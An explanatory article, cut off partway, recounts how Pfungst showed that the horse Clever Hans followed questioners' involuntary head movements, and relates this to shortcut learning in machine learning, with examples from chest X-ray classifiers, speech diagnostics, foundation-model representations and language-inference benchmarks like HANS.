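# Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans: Predictors That Succeed on Unintended or Unreadable Features

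## The horse, the experiments that explained him, and the terms carried over to machine learning

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who became famous in 1904 because he seemed able to count, calculate, read and tell the date. The psychologist Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, explained that the horse watched his questioners and stopped tapping out an answer when they unknowingly made a slight head movement. Machine learning researchers now use the horse's name for a program that gets answers right by relying on an accidental pattern in its training examples and goes wrong once that pattern is gone. A more recent term, the Actually Smart Hans Problem, describes the opposite situation, in which a program succeeds by using reliable patterns that people cannot identify. Short versions of the horse's story usually leave out the order of the experiments and the misleading results along the way,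 which are the parts that apply best to machine learning.

### Von Osten's pupil

Wilhelm von Osten had taught mathematics at a gymnasium, a German academic secondary school. He believed that a horse taught like a child would turn out to think like one. *The Elberfeld Horses* (Vezzani, 2013) dates the start of his work with Hans to 1900; he had already spent three years on another horse, which died. He taught in the courtyard of his apartment building with wooden pins, a school counting frame and a chart that gave every letter a pair of numbers. To teach "two", he set up two pins, said the words and guided the horse's right forefoot by hand until Hans tapped twice unaided. For addition, he covered some of the pins with a cloth, let Hans tap the number still in view, then lifted the cloth and said "and". He rewarded right answers with bread or carrots and never used a whip.

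By 1904, visitors were coming to the courtyard around noon to watch Hans for free. He tapped numbers with his right forefoot, nodded for "yes" and shook his head for "no" or "zero". Asked for two fifths plus one half, he tapped nine and then ten. He spelled the German word for "parasol" when someone asked what a woman was holding, gave the weekday for a date, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators judged him to be at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

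Some of Hans's behaviour looked like thinking. He tapped faster when the answer was a large number, as if he knew how far he had to go, and he sometimes finished with an emphatic tap of the left foot. He never seemed to look at the person asking. He also answered people other than his master, von Osten. The zoologist and African traveller Schillings arrived as a sceptic in July 1904 and found that Hans answered him correctly when von Osten was away, so anyone who suspected fraud now had to suspect Schillings too. Other explanations included a prodigious memory, signals from the brim of von Osten's hat, and "N-rays", a radiation that some people briefly believed the working brain gave off.

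### The commission of September 1904

Thirteen men met in September 1904 to settle whether the performance involved tricks, meaning deliberate signs. Carl Stumpf, director of the Psychological Institute of the University of Berlin, was among them, as were a zoo director, a veterinarian and Paul Busch, a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals. They left open whether the horse could think. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands while Busch watched him as a whole, and none of them noticed a signal. Their report of 12 September ruled out deliberate signs, as well as unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar", and called for a serious investigation. Part of the public took the report as confirmation that Hans could think.

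The commission was probably right that von Osten was not cheating, as nothing that came out later showed otherwise. But it was wrong about unintentional signs. The members reasoned that if von Osten had been making any of the movements that trainers use, on purpose or not, Busch would have seen them. Stumpf later admitted that he could not believe a horse would see movements that a circus manager missed. If there was an involuntary signal, he expected it to be a faint whisper through the nose.

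The commission also ran a better test but did not pursue it. In five trials, Schillings gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who did not know the number, then came in and asked Hans to do a calculation with it. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the answer. This could be excused, because Schillings had told the horse in two of the trials to repeat the number, and von Osten had warned beforehand that Hans would sense his master's ignorance and might play a prank. Pfungst later suggested that Hans might have been responding to a bystander who still had the number in mind, but he thought chance might also have played a part and left the case undecided.

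### Tests with and without the questioner's knowledge

The full investigation ran from 13 October to 29 November 1904, mostly in a canvas tent inside the courtyard. Stumpf supervised, his colleague Erich von Hornbostel kept the records, and Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, ran the experiments. Hans answered reliably only for von Osten and Schillings, so Pfungst first had to befriend the horse so that it would answer him too.

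In Pfungst's first test, which he called procedure without knowledge, nobody present knew the right answer, including the questioner. If Hans still answered correctly, he could think, and the inquiry was over. If he failed, he must depend on something that came from the people around him. But von Osten could blame a failure on fatigue, stubbornness or an unfamiliar set-up, so Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer. The horse, place and task stayed the same, so a bad mood could explain the failures only if it came and went with the questioner's knowledge.

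To test whether Hans could read numbers, someone held up cards that only he could see. He tapped the right number in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the answer, and in 8% of the 49 in which the questioner didn't. In one series, with von Osten asking, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that nobody else had seen, then 8 for an 8 that von Osten knew. He also tapped 17 for a 10 that only he had seen, and 10 for a 10 that von Osten knew. With written words, he was right in all 14 trials in which the questioner knew the answer and in none of the 12 in which the questioner didn't.

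Arithmetic needed a different test, since anyone who hears a sum can work it out. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans to add them. Only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated each problem and both men knew the numbers, he got 29 of 31.

In two smaller tests, Hans was right only when someone present knew the answer. Pfungst asked him to spell three words using the letter chart, on which Pfungst knew only the positions of "a" and "s". Hans got only those two letters right. In a calendar test, he gave the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates. This looks better than guesswork, but his groom was standing by and happened to know those four. A single bystander who knew the answer could spoil a test if the horse was used to watching him.

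### Finding the channel

These results showed that Hans needed help, but not when the help came or through which sense. Von Osten's theory was that Hans heard the question even when the questioner only spoke it inwardly. He backed this with demonstrations in which the horse failed whenever ear-muffs or a placard supposedly blocked the sound. When Pfungst repeated the demonstrations, Hans gave some correct answers with his hearing supposedly blocked, and he did just as well when Pfungst asked no question at all, aloud or inwardly. The help therefore had to come later, while Hans was tapping.

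The next step was to block the horse's view of the questioner, but the equipment nearly led to the wrong conclusion. Von Osten proposed holding a slate before his face, then tying a kind of bolster to the side of the horse's head, and both gave mixed results. He then agreed to blinders, but they were small and stuck out at an angle, so Hans, straining to see the questioner, could often peer round the edge. Pfungst sorted the trials by whether the horse had seen the questioner, had not, or might have. He later obtained blinders 15 centimetres square and sorted the trials with them the same way.

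| Correct answers | Questioner not seen | Undecided | Questioner seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersized blinders (108 trials) | 24% of 25 | 72% of 39 | 82% of 44 |
| Large blinders (102 trials) | 6% of 35 | 18% of 11 | 89% of 56 |

Von Osten counted the trials in the undecided column as ones in which the horse could not see, which made the results misleading. Counted that way, Hans answered about 34 of 64 problems "blind" with the small blinders, or 53%, far too many for luck, which would mean he did not need his eyes. A Berlin newspaper reported that Hans answered correctly with blinders on. The same method gives about 4 of 46 for the large blinders. The horse had not changed between the two sets; the small blinders had not blocked his view as intended. Nor can the low score with the large blinders be explained by their upsetting him, since he also wore them in the trials where he could see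 the questioner and scored high.

### The head jerk

With the search narrowed to sight, Pfungst watched von Osten until he found the signal. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, von Osten's head jerked up slightly, and Hans swung his foot back and stopped. Schillings and three other questioners made larger versions of the same movements.

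Two observers with stop-watches timed the questioner and the horse separately, to test whether the questioner relaxed only because the horse had stopped. When Pfungst or Schillings was asking, the questioner's head moved first in the large majority of timings. The timings for von Osten, the most important questioner, were much less clear because his movements were so hard to see, and some series suggested that the horse stopped first. Taken alone, they would be weak evidence that he cued the horse.

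Producing the movement on purpose settled the matter. Hans did nothing while the questioner stood upright, whatever anyone asked him, but he started to tap without any question when the questioner leaned forward, even when Pfungst merely stooped to write a note. When a man asked him to add 3 and 4 and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. When asked for 13, he went on to 20 if the questioner stayed down that long. All 26 trials of this kind came out the same way. The investigators already knew that the jerk and the stopping went together, and these trials, by setting the jerk against the correct answer, showed that Hans followed the jerk.

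The same method explained details of Hans's behavior that had looked like intelligence. In 31 of 34 trials, Hans tapped faster the further the questioner leaned, and von Osten leaned further when he expected a large number. Hans gave his emphatic final tap with the left foot when the questioner jerked his head but did not straighten up completely. Answers that were off by one, which visitors had taken for counting mistakes, occurred because the questioner jerked his head slightly too early or too late.

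Hans relied on different signals in different tasks. When he had to fetch a coloured cloth from a row, he followed the direction von Osten's head and body were pointing. Of the 63 mistakes he made for von Osten in these trials, 73% were to a cloth next to the correct one, whatever its colour. We would expect this pattern from an animal judging a line of sight, whereas a horse that confused the names of colours would have no reason to prefer neighbouring cloths.

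### Pfungst plays the horse

It was still unclear why Hans had answered about forty people more or less readily, since many of them had never trained a horse and had no obvious reason to make the same movement as von Osten. From November 1904 Pfungst took the horse's place in the laboratory. A volunteer stood beside him and thought hard of a number or a simple sum, and Pfungst tapped with his right hand until he believed he saw the signal to stop. He tried this with 25 people, including children of five and six. None of them knew what he was looking for, and 23 made the involuntary movement. With the better subjects he could tell how they had divided a number in their heads, for instance 12 as 5 and 5 and 2.

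Unlike Hans, Pfungst and the volunteer could both write down what had happened. In one trial Pfungst, who was tapping, stopped at 3 after seeing a slight jerk. The volunteer had been thinking of 4, but had noted independently that he was too tense to get beyond 3, so Pfungst had reproduced the volunteer's mistake. Pfungst explained the movement as a release of tension. He thought people brace themselves as the expected number approaches and let go when it arrives. The head then shifts towards a more comfortable position, so someone who begins with the head bowed raises it.

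He also fastened levers to the heads of four subjects and recorded their movements on a revolving drum. The average jerk was about one millimetre high. He estimated that von Osten's jerks were at most a fifth of a millimetre.

### A signal that people could not see

The movement's small size helps explain why the thirteen men of the commission missed it. People kept missing it even after Stumpf's report of 9 December 1904 announced that Hans was using involuntary movements. Schillings told many spectators what kind to look for, but they came back saying there was nothing to see. One count who knew about the movements before his visit could not detect them in von Osten, or in himself when he questioned Hans alone. Even Pfungst, who had laboratory practice in catching very brief sights, found the movements difficult to pick out from von Osten's constant fidgeting.

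Hans was relying on a signal that was in front of nearly everyone in the courtyard, but they could not read it because it was hard to see and they weren't looking for it. Once Pfungst had described the signal, anybody could understand that a man was raising his head very slightly, without needing a new concept. In the Actually Smart Hans Problem, people lack the concept they would need to understand the signal. Hans is still a useful warning, because his audience's failure to find a signal was only weak evidence that he wasn't using one.

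People who relied on what they saw continued to believe that horses could think. Vezzani reports that the jeweller Karl Krall inherited Hans in 1909 and taught other horses in Elberfeld, which appeared to calculate roots in a few seconds. Eminent visitors testified that no signals were involved. Krall refused Pfungst's three requests to study the horses and conceded that the few similar trials he ran himself had largely failed. In 1913 a professional conjurer found that one of the horses stopped tapping when a groom slightly shook his head, this time apparently on purpose.

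### How the lessons taught the wrong thing

Pfungst had not seen the lessons, but he reconstructed how Hans had probably learned to follow von Osten's head movements without being deliberately trained to do so. In his account, the pins, balls and spoken words changed from one problem to the next, and the words meant nothing to the horse. But von Osten, who leaned over to watch Hans's foot, always straightened up after the right number of taps. Hans got a carrot only if he stopped then. Von Osten was rewarding correct answers, and Hans could give them by stopping when he saw the movement.

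As Hans succeeded more often, his master grew less tense, and the movement that cued Hans became smaller. With four years of practice, the horse learned to respond to it anyway. By the end the movement was too small for other people to see, and Hans seemed to answer entirely on his own. Pfungst called this an unintended by-product of a real attempt at education.

### The vocabulary

In machine learning, a predictor is a system that maps an input to an answer, such as a classifier that sorts X-ray images into healthy and diseased, or a language model that responds to a question with text. Hans was a predictor in this sense. His input was everything he could see and hear in the courtyard, and his answer was a number of taps. The comparison is loose in one respect, because a classifier usually has its whole input before it answers. Hans received the part he relied on while he was tapping, so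 he never knew in advance which tap would be the last.

A feature is any property of the input that a predictor can use, whether or not people have a word for it. The numeral on the card and the angle of the questioner's back were both features of Hans's input. A cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in training and testing but not under all the conditions that matter. The questioner's head jerk was a cue because it correlated with the right answer only when the questioner knew that answer and was paying attention.

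Whether a feature counts as a cue depends on what people want the predictor for. Hans failed only as a calculator. He was excellent at detecting when a person expected the tapping to end, and the head jerk was the right feature to watch for that purpose.

Training data are the examples from which a predictor learns. For Hans, these were the years of lessons, in which carrots marked the right answers. Test data are examples kept out of training and used to check what the predictor has learned. Hans's test data were the visitors' questions, many of which were new to him. He did well because the person in front of him knew the answer, as in the lessons, and nobody had thought to vary this. A high score on new questions shows that a predictor has done more than memorise the old ones, but if two features always point to the same answer, the score cannot show which one the predictor used.

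Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictor was trained and tested on and the data it is later used on. It can happen by accident, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Pfungst caused one deliberately when he turned the cards away from the questioner. The change would have seemed trivial to a spectator, since Hans still had the same card in front of him, but his score on the cards fell from 98% to 8%. Researchers use the same method when they edit a model's input to see whether its answer changes.

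Two problems in machine learning are now named after the horse. The Clever Hans problem is that a predictor may succeed by relying on a cue, and will then fail when the cue disappears or changes. The Actually Smart Hans Problem, which the philosopher Florian Boge named, is that a predictor may succeed by using features that generalise well but for which people have no concept.

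## How training produces a predictor that relies on the wrong cue

Von Osten rewarded Hans for stopping at the right number, regardless of what made him stop. Most predictors learn similarly. In supervised learning, developers give each training example a label, the answer the predictor should produce. A program adjusts the predictor's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its answers match the labels more closely. The program looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of L(f(x), y) over the examples, where f(x) is the predictor's answer to the input x, y is the label, and L is a penalty that grows with the difference between them.

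The formula doesn't specify how the predictor should reach its answer. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs labelled "waterbird" or "landbird". The labels don't indicate what makes a bird a waterbird. If most of the waterbirds are in front of water, a predictor can lower its average error by detecting either webbed feet or water, and training favours whichever lowers it more, or sooner. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) likewise argues, in a short formal account, that if a cue predicts the label about as well as the whole input does in the training data, the predictor can reach a low error from the cue alone.

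Developers usually shuffle one collection of data and split it into training and test sets, so the test photographs have the same share of waterbirds over water as the training photographs. Pathak and colleagues list this kind of split among the causes of the Clever Hans effect, because it carries the bias into the test. It can also mislead developers choosing between two predictors, since the one that relies on the water may well get the higher score.

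### A worked example

Suppose a predictor has to answer yes or no, and both answers are equally common. Each input has a valid feature, which points to the right answer 80% of the time under all conditions, and a cue, which points to the right answer 95% of the time in the training data. Whichever answer is right, the cue is wrong equally often whether or not the feature is wrong.

The best predictor combines the two features using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For the valid feature this is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and for the cue it is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The predictor adds a feature's log-odds when the feature points to yes, subtracts them when it points to no, and answers yes if the total is above zero. Because 2.94 is larger than 1.39, it always follows the cue when the two disagree. This is the right policy on the training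 data, where the two disagree on about 230 of every 1,000 examples and the cue is right on 190 of those.

| Condition | Best predictor from training | Predictor using only the valid feature |
|---|---|---|
| Test data from the same source | 95% | 80% |
| Cue becomes random | 50% | 80% |
| Cue is absent | 80% | 80% |

A random cue reduces accuracy more than a missing one. A missing cue adds nothing to the total, so the answer depends on the valid feature. But the predictor still gives a random cue a weight of 2.94, which is enough to override the valid feature, so it would be right only half the time. Its confidence would barely drop, to an average of about 91%, because the valid feature still raises or lowers the total as before. The 80% in the last row assumes that the predictor treats a missing cue as no evidence either way. A real network may instead have learned that a missing marker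 means "healthy".

More data from the same source would not help, because the cue is the more reliable guide there. Adding other valid features might help. Two independent features that are each right 80% of the time have combined log-odds of 2.77, slightly less than the cue's. Three have 4.16, enough to outweigh the cue when all three agree.

### Features that are easy to fit

In this example the predictor relies on the cue because the cue is more accurate, but a predictor can also rely on a less accurate cue that is easier to learn. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to produce predictors that rely on features a simple rule can use. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) defines a feature as simpler if the boundary between two classes needs fewer straight pieces to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. A single straight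 cut on colour separates white swans from bears, except for polar bears. A boundary based on shape could be almost perfect, but it would need many more pieces.

They then built images in which both kinds of feature predicted the class perfectly. Each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. After training networks on these images, they replaced the top or bottom half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Scrambling the photographs made essentially no difference to the networks' outputs, while scrambling the digits reduced performance to chance. The networks had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks, although the photographs alone were enough to tell the classes apart. Training several networks together did not fix this, and neither did adversarial training, which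 adds deliberately misleading examples. The networks were capable of using the photographs, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that gets them to do so.

In another of the artificial datasets, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other 49 features allowed perfect accuracy but needed a boundary with four pieces. The networks still relied on the simple feature. Training therefore missed the predictor with the lowest error, which contradicts the usual defence of simplicity bias, that it helps networks generalise. However, these datasets were built to bring out the effect, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to ordinary data.

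*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a formula for when a stronger but less accurate cue dominates a valid feature in a linear predictor with only those two inputs. The valid feature always agrees with the label and has strength b, meaning the size of the number that represents it in the input. The cue has strength s and agrees with the label a fraction α of the time. The cue dominates when s(2α − 1) > b, so a cue that is right 95% of the time needs to be only about 11% stronger than the valid feature. If both weights start at zero, the first adjustments that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, makes to them are proportional to the two sides of the inequality. When the inequality holds, the predictor therefore gives the cue the larger weight from the first step.

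*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for small neural networks. In its setup, the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative by itself. Networks can learn this rule from a known number of examples, but that number is no longer enough when a simpler feature also correlates with the label.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total for a predictor is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor itself, plus N times the average number of extra bits per label needed to correct its mistakes, where N is the number of examples. With little data, the predictor's own description makes up most of the total, so a simple cue gives the shortest one. If the valid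 rule takes, say, 9,000 more bits to describe than the cue but saves 0.3 bits per example, it gives the shorter total after 30,000 examples.

This only works if the valid rule is the more accurate of the two, which it isn't in the worked example. With still more data, the preference can shift again, to a complicated predictor that identifies the source of each example and uses whatever cues hold for that source. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits, with colour as the simple cue and hidden watermark patterns as the complicated one, and the networks switched features much as the theory predicts. According to this theory, simplicity bias can protect a predictor from complicated cues when the amount of data is in a middle range.

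The cause of the bias is less settled. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that found it in untrained networks with random weights, which suggests that it comes from how the networks are built. But the training procedure also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared standard gradient descent with Muon, a newer procedure that makes networks learn features at a more even pace, on digit images with one telltale pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright.

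### Four names for related things

Researchers use several names for this problem, often loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* proposes definitions that distinguish properties of the data from the behaviour of the predictor. A spurious correlation is a correlation in the data between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A predictor takes a shortcut when it bases its answers on a spurious correlation. Clever Hans behaviour is the same thing as relying on a shortcut.

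In causal inference, a confounder is something that influences two other things and so makes them correlate. For example, the hospital where an X-ray is taken can affect both how the image looks, because equipment differs, and how likely the patient is to be ill, because hospitals treat different kinds of patients. The hospital is then the confounder, and a marker its technicians place on the image is the cue. Many machine learning papers instead call the marker itself a confounder.

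The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. Waterbirds spend more time near water, whereas a photographer's copyright tag might appear mainly on pictures of horses because of how the pictures were collected. Better sampling can remove the correlation between the tag and the label, but waterbirds would still be correlated with water in a representative sample.

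### Hospital markers in pneumonia X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks trained on chest X-rays from some hospitals would work at others. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In the Mount Sinai set, 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

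They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Tested on each source separately, it scored only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the combined test. Much of the 0.931 could therefore have come from recognising which hospital an image came from.

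Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

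| Pneumonia rate in training: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the label, the network did better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and tended to do worse on images from elsewhere. This is the strongest part of the study, because the sets were designed to differ only in where the sick patients came from. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and networks trained on a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana.

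A network trained and tested at one hospital can still rely on the wrong cue. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient from emergency-department X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, researchers training COVID-19 detectors had few X-rays of infected patients and often took images of uninfected patients from a different source. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive images, gathered largely from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They called this near worst-case confounding, because any feature that distinguished the two collections also predicted the disease perfectly.

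On X-rays from hospitals in Valencia, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the team counted only the Valencia images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a different definition of "positive" does not explain it. A second set of networks, trained on the Valencia images, also performed worse on images from the first set's training sources, even though the Valencia images all came from one region.

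In one pair of images, the team swapped the left-or-right markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a healthy one. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 then rose about a million-fold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

A test at a new hospital can also fail to reveal that a network relies on the wrong cue, if that cue predicts the disease at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, equally well in both collections. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both, a network can use it and still pass the test. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. The harm to patients was probably small, since DeGrave told the University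 of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent".

### Silence in clinical speech recordings

The same problem has turned up in attempts to diagnose illness from voice recordings. Earlier researchers had detected Alzheimer's disease in a standard set of recordings with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for similar effects in five other collections. They trained the same type of classifier on the full recordings, on only the first second, and on only the parts where a speech detector found no speech. They always tested it on speakers who were not in the training data.

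The scores below are weighted F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and false alarms. They come from the version of the experiment that used wav2vec 2.0, a network that turns sound into numerical features.

| Collection and what the classifier predicts | First second | Non-speech only | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO: dysarthria (impaired control of speech) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
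| DAIC-WOZ: depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS: where the recording was made | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| MDVR-KCL: Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz: Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The evidence differs between collections. TORGO gives the most worrying diagnostic result. The classifier did better without the speech than with it, and in a related test it still scored 0.92 on non-speech after the researchers equalised the loudness. But TORGO has only 15 speakers, which leaves about three for testing. The depression result is weaker than it looks, because about three quarters of the participants were not depressed, and always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66. In the MDVR-KCL recordings the classifier did need the speech, at least with these features. Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so that row shows only that a classifier can identify where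 a recording was made.

Jouaiti and Ma do not identify the cues, and they acknowledge that the cues may not explain all of the performance. Pauses and breathing can also change with illness, so some of the information in the non-speech stretches may be medical.

### Faults that spread from one model to many

In all these cases, labels guided the training. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in the data without using labels. Developers often use it to produce a representation, which turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Others can then train a small classifier on these lists for their own task, using far fewer labelled examples. Large models used in this way for many tasks are called foundation models.

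Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that representations can depend on the wrong cue before anyone has chosen a task. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on the representation from PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, using NIH images and a mixed public collection. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It was right about every NIH image, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 healthy patients from the mixed collection. The researchers found that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 images as similar because of writing on the X-rays.

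A classifier of this kind only multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the results. If the representation has large numbers for text and almost none for the lungs, training can change the weights but cannot recover the missing information. Every team that builds on the representation starts with this weakness, even if its own labels are flawless, and a test set from its usual source may not reveal it. PubMedCLIP itself got the weakness from CLIP, a general model that learned by matching images with text from the internet. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, calls such models a "single point of failure".

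The effect also appeared with everyday photographs. CLIP's accuracy at telling types of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every picture. Two other unsupervised models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded strongly to people but not to logos. Many photographs of fish show someone holding the catch. On a balanced set of pictures that all included people, their accuracy at naming the fish fell by 3.6 and 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a supervised network with the same architecture.

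Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these faults come more from the learning method than from the data. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match two altered crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle makes the crops easy to match. CLIP learns to match pictures with text, so words in a picture are useful to it. The argument is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different data, so comparing it with the other two doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

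In a factory example, a detector looked for defective products by measuring how far each new image was, pixel by pixel, from images of faultless ones. It missed 4% of defects. When the images were shrunk with a better method, which smoothed out fine grain, it missed 26%, because the grain had been adding to the distance and pushing defective products over the threshold for being flagged.

The researchers then changed how the detector adds up the differences between pixels, but kept the same training images. Plain differences let faint grain across the whole picture count for a lot, and with them the F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 after the switch. With squared differences, it fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Fourth powers give most weight to large differences, such as a real crack, and with them the score fell from 0.91 to 0.83. Since the data were the same each time, the method must explain why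 the drops differed, though none of the detectors could have used the grain if it had not been in the images.

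## Language models that answer from cues in the question

The medical classifiers picked up cues from how people collected X-rays and recordings. A language model can pick up cues from how people write test questions and from signs of what the person asking wants. The usual training method can also give the model a cue by showing it part of the correct answer.

### HANS and the overlap rule

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, has 392,702 training pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were scoring well on MNLI partly by answering "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis) whenever the premise contained every word of the hypothesis.

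The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and the rule correctly gives "entailment". Swapping the two people in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge". This no longer implies the hypothesis, but it still contains all of the hypothesis's words, so the rule still gives "entailment". A model that works out who paid whom will change its answer.

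In the MNLI training data, 2,158 pairs support the rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right on 89% of these pairs. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a second simple rule.

McCoy and his co-authors used templates to generate 30,000 new pairs. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. They called the set HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, and used it to test four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. All four were almost always right on the half where the rule works, but they mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got every pair wrong that swapped subject and object. People recruited online scored 76% overall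 and did about equally well on both halves, so the difficulty of the sentences can't explain why the models' errors fell mainly in one half.

BERT was probably capable of the grammatical analysis that HANS requires, since it did well on other tests that involve telling subjects from objects. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data, it did very well on HANS, but it improved on only some of the sentence types they had left out of the added data. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a standard BERT trained without such pairs still scores about 10% on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, compared with 84.6% on MNLI.

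*NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, a 2019 essay in The Gradient, called the HANS result an instance of the Clever Hans effect. It also described work by Niven and Kao on a test in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two assumptions connects them. BERT scored 77%, but it still scored 71% when it saw only the two assumptions. Words such as "not" helped BERT pick the right one. After Niven and Kao balanced these words between right and wrong answers, BERT's score fell to chance.

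### Newer models on altered questions

Recent models can do the task that BERT failed, but the cues still affect them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted words from test pairs and measured how much of its above-chance performance each of eight large language models kept. Without nouns, people often cannot tell whether one sentence implies the other, but the seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool earlier models. The eighth, Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both.

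The models might have seen MNLI during training and recognised the damaged sentences. To test this, the researchers made new pairs based on Wikipedia text dated after 1 September 2026, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 that avoided its best-known cues.

| New pairs | Complete sentences: accuracy | Nouns removed: performance kept | Only nouns and verbs left: performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI style | 98–100% | 50–75% | 42–59% |
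| Without the known cues | 93–98% | 37–57% | 62–74% |

With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. This advantage reversed in all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs left, which removed words such as "not" and "never". Memorisation cannot explain these results, because the pairs were new. But the models also got nearly all of the cue-free pairs right when no words were removed, so they could draw the inference without the cue. The exact percentages are less certain, because a single volunteer checked most of the pairs and the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

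A cue does more damage when it points to the wrong answer. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation beyond counting the days.

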